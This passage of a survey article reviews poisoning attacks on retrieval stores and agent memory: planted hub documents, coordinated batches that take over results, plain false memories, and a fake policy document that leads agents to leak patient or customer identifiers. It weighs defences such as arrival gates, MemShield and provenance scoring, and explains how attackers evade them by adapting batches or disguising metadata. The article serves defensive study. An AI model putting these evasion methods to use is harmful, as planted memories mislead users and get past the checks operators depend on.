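| Planted hub for all subjects, inserted as an embedding | 100% |
| Planted hub for one topic, inserted as an embedding | 100% |
| Planted hub for one topic, written as text | 91% |
| Natural hub | 86% |
| Random document from the store | 1.2% |
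| Overview or definition | 1.1% |
| Wikipedia passage on another subject | 0% |

The 91 per cent is an average over five runs, and in the worst run the gate caught 79 per cent. With one of the five embedding models tested, the gate caught only 58 per cent of hubs aimed at a single topic.

The gate can't distinguish planted hubs from natural ones, so a reviewer has to tell them apart. Natural hubs here are the 1 per cent of documents retrieved by the most queries. The gate flags 86 per cent of them, which would account for most of its 1.2 per cent false-alarm rate on random documents.

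Adding a document took 29.3 milliseconds, including 0.9 milliseconds for the check. Most of the total was spent computing the document's embedding. The time needed for the check depends on the number of reference queries and hardly at all on the size of the store.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* describes a scanner from researchers at Cisco and elsewhere that looks for hubs already in a store. It runs thousands of sample queries, counts how often each entry appears in the results, and measures how far each count is above the median. It also checks whether the queries that retrieve an entry cover many unrelated subjects. In two collections of about 5,000 images, each with ten planted hubs, nine of the ten highest-scoring items were planted, and all ten planted hubs were in the top 20.

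This scan can miss a hub for one subject because broader hubs score higher. When the researchers added 15 harmless broad hubs to a store, none of the ten planted single-subject hubs made the ten-item review list. A scan limited to queries on the targeted subject found all ten, but an operator may not know which subject to scan.

The researchers also scanned a million real web passages with no planted hubs. None of the passages selected for review scored above 10, while planted hubs in the smaller collections had scored between 13 and 17. Reviewing the top 0.1 per cent would still mean reading 1,000 passages. They left testing against hubs designed to avoid the scanner for future work.

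Pathak and Sharma ran the scanner on their own data, and it caught every planted hub, as their gate did. The gate's advantage is timing, because with the scanner a new hub stays active until the next scan.

### Ten ordinary documents for one query

Pathak and Sharma reported a serious weakness in their own gate in *Coverage Is Not Containment* (August 2026). The gate checks documents one at a time, and a document written for one narrow question usually matches few reference queries, so ten such documents can each pass and together fill the top ten results for that question.

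In tests with planted embeddings, ten planted documents took an average of 9.96 of the ten places in the results with exact search and 9.9 with HNSW. The researchers then used ordinary readable text and had Qwen2.5-7B answer from the results. The planted documents took all ten places, and the model repeated their claim for 88 per cent of the targeted queries, compared with none when the documents were absent. The claim was an invented code, so success was easy to measure, but the model had no prior knowledge that could contradict it. A false statement about a familiar fact might succeed less often.

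A gate could examine documents that arrive together instead of one by one. Pathak and Sharma added two such checks, one for documents that are unusually similar to each other and one for documents that match the same reference queries. An attacker who adapted to both still took an average of 4.5 places out of ten, and 7.8 on a second collection of general web text. Stricter settings didn't help until the checks also flagged every legitimate upload on a single topic.

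A group of planted entries can look like a legitimate specialist upload. Suppose a hospital adds ten papers on a rare disease that its store barely covers. The papers arrive together, resemble one another, match few reference queries, and will fill the results for a question about that disease. Ten planted documents about the disease can have the same properties. The embeddings don't show which group is accurate or whether anyone wanted it added.

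Pathak and Sharma express this as a mathematical limit. Let $A$ be the distribution of planted batches and $B$ the distribution of legitimate batches of the same size. For any test $D$ that uses only the embeddings of the documents in the batch and the reference queries,

$$\text{detection rate}(D)-\text{false-alarm rate}(D)\le \text{TV}(A,B)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The bound holds because whether a test flags a batch depends only on the batch, the reference queries and perhaps some randomness in the test, so the probability of flagging can't differ between $A$ and $B$ by more than this distance. If the distance is 0.03, for example, a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can catch at most 4 per cent of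 attacks.

The proposition assumes that the test can't see later queries, the documents' sources or their text, and it doesn't establish how large the distance is in practice. To investigate that, the researchers trained a classifier on thousands of planted and legitimate batches, using every measurement they could derive from the embeddings and reference queries. It caught 4.2 per cent of attacks at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

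That result depends on the legitimate batches chosen for comparison. The researchers took real documents on a shared topic and moved their embeddings to where an attack's would be. The classifier couldn't distinguish these from attacks, but it perfectly distinguished attacks from real specialist uploads whose embeddings hadn't been moved. The low detection rate therefore applies to a store that often receives honest uploads in the same locations as attacks. It is unclear how many stores do.

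A better classifier might still find a difference between the distributions, because one classifier's performance gives only a minimum for the distance between them. Pathak and Sharma treat this classifier's failure as a limit on all arrival-time tests, but it doesn't prove that every such test must fail.

### Monitoring demand

Once people start searching, the operator can see which queries retrieve a new group of documents. Pathak and Sharma's demand detector flags a query if many of its results are recent and few other queries retrieve the same documents. A new group of documents therefore looks legitimate if many people's queries retrieve it and suspicious if only one query does.

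In a test on 300 attacks and 300 legitimate new uploads, the detector caught every attack with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for the arrival-time classifier. The following illustration applies both sets of rates to 100,000 benign uploads and ten planted ones, treating each upload as a separate decision.

| | Classifier on arrival | Demand detector |
|---|---|---|
| Benign uploads flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
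| Planted uploads flagged, on average | 0.42 | 10 |
| Share of flagged uploads that are planted | 0.04% | 1.0% |

With the classifier, a reviewer would examine about 2,400 benign uploads for every planted one found. Even with the demand detector, 99 per cent of the alarms would be false, because benign uploads far outnumber planted ones.

The classifier checks a whole batch at once, so it would flag all ten planted documents or miss all ten, and it would miss them about 96 per cent of the time. The demand detector checks queries, so the number of checks depends on how often people search. At the same false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a million benign queries would produce 10,000 false alarms.

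Pathak and Sharma tested the demand detector only against attackers who did not adapt to it, so the 100 per cent result applies only to such attackers. They acknowledge that the detector's signal weakens if the targeted question is popular, the planted documents are no longer recent, or an attacker can create artificial demand.

The detector may also work poorly on an agent's memory. In the test, many queries retrieved each legitimate upload, but a personal assistant may need a true memory only once. A new note about a guest's allergy, used for one dinner, would be in as little demand as a planted document. The detector also checks past searches only periodically, so an agent may act on planted entries before anyone sees an alarm.

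### Plain false statements

Many arrival filters read an entry's text instead of its embedding and look for signs of an attack, such as commands addressed to the model. A false statement can contain none of these signs. According to Dash and colleagues, this is why defences against hidden instructions miss many false memories, which the agent saves because they look like valid facts.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) reports a test of Aegis, the memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company, in which none of 360 false memories was rejected. For each of 120 LongMemEval questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that gave the same wrong answer. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the false memory put the number at 15. The 360 false memories made up about 1.2 per cent of the store.

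Aegis checks each new memory's format, scans it for passwords and other secrets, applies rules for spotting hidden instructions, and can use a language model to classify the text. It accepted all 360 false memories, and accuracy on the questions fell from 85 to 30 per cent. A filter that caught 1 per cent of such memories would have about a 3 per cent chance of missing all 360, assuming each detection is independent.

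The paper's abstract slightly overstates the filter's performance. It gives a detection rate of 83.2 per cent for instructions hidden in outside content and a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent on harmless text that contains suspicious words. In the detailed results, the full filter has the same detection rate but a false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent. The 1.5 per cent figure comes from a version without the language model, and that version detected 62.0 per cent of the hidden instructions. All of its detections came from the check for secrets, which recognised strings that looked like passwords.

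This correction doesn't weaken the main finding. The text alone doesn't show how many playlists someone has, so a better filter of the same kind would face the same problem. The experiment covers only one system, but the argument applies to any filter that has nothing to compare a statement with.

Comparing a new memory with existing ones can expose some contradictions, but an honest correction, such as a new date for the Lisbon flight, also contradicts what is already stored.

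Other checks on arrival look for statistical anomalies. *MEMSAD* (2026) presents one that takes about 2 milliseconds per new entry. It adds no computation to later searches, unlike A-MemGuard, which compares retrieved memories with one another at every search. An anomaly check can catch entries tuned to rank high in searches, but a plain false sentence may not be unusual in any way the check measures.

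### MemShield's two detectors

After a search, a defence can check how the retrieved entries relate to each other. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) presents a system that first checks whether several retrieved memories have the same writer, were written close together in time, or carry the same context label, such as a session name. This step ignores the memories' content. The system combines these signals into a score and, if the score is high enough, flags the results without using a language model.

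Otherwise, a language model estimates the probability that each retrieved memory is malicious. MemShield flags the results if the highest estimate exceeds a threshold based on 30 sets of clean results, and accepts them if not.

The researchers tested this on coordinated attacks in which at least two of the four retrieved memories were planted. The table gives detection rates for the language model alone, the metadata check alone and the full system.

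| Language model | Model alone | Metadata alone | MemShield | MemShield false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 99% | 99% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 99% | 99% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 99% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 99% | 99% | 6.4% |

The metadata check accounted for nearly all of the detection. Mistral rated almost every memory as malicious, so its threshold rose to the maximum and no score could exceed it. The average false-alarm rate of 9.6 per cent is high for a system that runs at every search, since it would flag about one in ten sets of clean results.

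Deshmukh and colleagues report that MemShield made 68 per cent fewer language-model calls than a system that checks every memory. That saving depends on the mix of results in each test, which had 60 poisoned sets and 30 clean ones. The metadata check catches 99 per cent of the poisoned sets and flags about 5 per cent of the clean ones, so it settles about 68 per cent of cases without the language model, which matches the reported saving. In ordinary use, almost all results are clean and about 95 per cent of those go on to the language model, so the saving would be closer to 5 per cent.

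Detection also fell when attackers disguised the metadata, to 73 per cent when the planted memories had different writers, 87 per cent when their dates were spread out, and 47 per cent when all three signals were disguised. MemShield isn't designed to catch a single planted memory, because one entry gives it no pattern to find. It might also raise more false alarms in a personal assistant than these tests suggest, because four genuine notes from one conversation about a trip would share a writer, a time and a session.

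### Ranking by source

Dash and colleagues recommend recording each memory's provenance, meaning where it came from, so that the search can demote or quarantine entries from untrusted sources. This can help against false entries even when the system can't tell that they are false. But it can also demote a correct entry from an unknown website or let through a trusted person's mistake, so designers have to decide how much the source should count in the ranking.

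Karunanidhi's system adds a source score to the similarity score. Leaving out terms that don't affect this comparison, a memory's score is

$$\text{score}=w_s\,\text{sim}+w_t\,\tau$$

where $w_s$ and $w_t$ are weights and $\tau$ is 0 for an untrusted source and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An untrusted memory therefore ranks higher only if its similarity to the query is greater by at least $0.7\,w_t/w_s$. With the system's default weights of 0.60 and 0.15, that margin is 0.175. The false memories were 0.32 more similar to the questions than the genuine evidence was, so they easily overcame it.

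He then raised the source weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. The table shows the accuracy of the agent's answers, which was 85.0 per cent without false memories.

| Contents of the store | Source ignored | Default weights | Higher source weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the false memories come from untrusted sources | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
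| Many irrelevant memories also come from untrusted sources | 31.7% | – | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the needed evidence comes from untrusted sources | 85.8% | – | 4.2% |

The default weights made no reliable difference. The higher source weight helped when untrusted memories were false or irrelevant, but it hid the right answer when that answer came from an untrusted source. A trusted memory with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.47, which beats the 0.45 scored by an untrusted memory that matches the query perfectly. With about 250 memories per question, at least 15 trusted ones were always similar enough to fill the results.

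The last row is an extreme case, because all the evidence came from untrusted sources. But an agent that answers questions from email and web pages gets much of its useful information from such sources. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories can come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't tested this. The closest evidence comes from the ToolFlood tests, where limiting the number of tools per publisher kept legitimate tools in the list but often didn't stop the agent from choosing a planted one.

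### Limiting what untrusted content can do

A source label is useful only if it stays with the information. When an agent summarises a web page and saves the summary, the system may record the agent as the source, so a stranger's claim looks like the agent's own knowledge. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested five types of defence on eight models. The tests included attacks that disguised a claim's origin through summaries, trusted tools that repeated the claim, or false corroboration.

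These disguised attacks succeeded 68 per cent of the time against a defence that scored memories by their content, and 47 per cent against one that tracked which records a memory came from. Louck's own defence fixes a memory's authority when the system writes it, based on the memory's original source, and a later summary can't raise that authority. Before the agent acts, a simple rule checks whether the memories behind the action have enough authority. No attack succeeded in his tests, and the agent completed as many legitimate actions as it did without the defence. The check took about a microsecond, compared with about two seconds for a language model's judgement.

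This approach is a form of information-flow control, which labels data by source and limits what it can influence. It can stop text in an unknown email from authorising a payment, but it protects the agent's actions better than its beliefs. The agent doesn't need special authority to answer a question such as how many playlists the user has, so a planted entry can still make the answer wrong.

Torres and colleagues use source information earlier, when the search returns a memory. A language model judges each memory against the user's request and discards any that contains an instruction unless the memory's source is trusted. This allows legitimate standing instructions, but the defence depends on accurate source labels.

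### False policies and the "Misattribution Gap"

A lost source label can also mislead the people who investigate a failure. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies three agents that write reports using a shared document store. An attacker uploads one document that looks like a company policy, and the agents follow it and include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules prohibit. If the company blames the model and retrains it, the document stays in the store and the problem returns.

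In five models, a planted policy raised the share of outputs with a prohibited identifier by an average of 51 to 69 percentage points, depending on the model. The averages leave out five of the 70 planted policies, for which the researchers measured no effect. The planted policy also had little competition, because the store held only 90 other documents and each search returned three.

The paper's abstract overstates how well the planted policies evaded detection. Two of the four safety classifiers, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, detected nothing, but the abstract reports this of all four. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20 per cent of the final reports. WildGuard flagged 30 per cent of the final reports and 14 per cent of the planted policies when they were uploaded.

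The abstract also reports that the attribution system identified the model as the cause of all 64 documented failures. The system was one of three methods the researchers used to trace failures, so this result doesn't show that other methods, or human investigators, would make the same mistake.

Ahad and colleagues also prove that auditing a model from its session logs alone can't show whether the model or its memory is at fault, because a faulty model with a clean memory could produce the same logs as a sound model with a poisoned one. An investigator who can also search the store can remove a suspect document and run the task again. The researchers' test identified the entry responsible for a change in the output in 87.5 per cent of cases, with no false alarms.

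*Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) reports that records of an agent's tool calls can distinguish attacks through memory from hidden instructions that bypass it. This helps identify how an attack arrived, but it doesn't establish whether a given failure came from an attack or from the model.

The paper's evidence for lasting source labels is stronger. FIDES, an earlier information-flow system designed to protect a single session, lost its label between sessions in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. When Ahad and colleagues stored the label with the document and checked it at retrieval, they blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. Deciding which uploads deserve a trusted label remains difficult, because a genuine new policy may arrive by the same route as a false one.

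### Answering from each entry separately

Some defences limit each entry's influence without requiring information about its source. RobustRAG, which Pathak and Sharma discuss, has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage therefore can't affect the answers drawn from other passages, and if only a few passages are planted, the method can guarantee that they won't determine the final answer.

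The guarantee fails when planted entries are the majority. If they fill all ten places, all ten separate answers come from the attacker.

Planted entries can also win a simple vote when they are a minority of the entries retrieved, because most of the others may not contain an answer. In Karunanidhi's test, each search returned 15 memories, of which three on average were false. LongMemEval questions often depend on a single past conversation. If one genuine memory gives the right number of playlists, three false ones give the same wrong number and the other 11 don't mention playlists, the false answer wins three to one.

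Consensus checks can also block legitimate documents. In tests by Ahad and colleagues, A-MemGuard missed half of their planted policies and blocked 80 per cent of legitimate compliance documents. A new rule may be the only entry on its subject, so no other entry can corroborate it.

Separate answers are also a poor fit for questions that need several memories together, such as the one about the address of Ana's conference.
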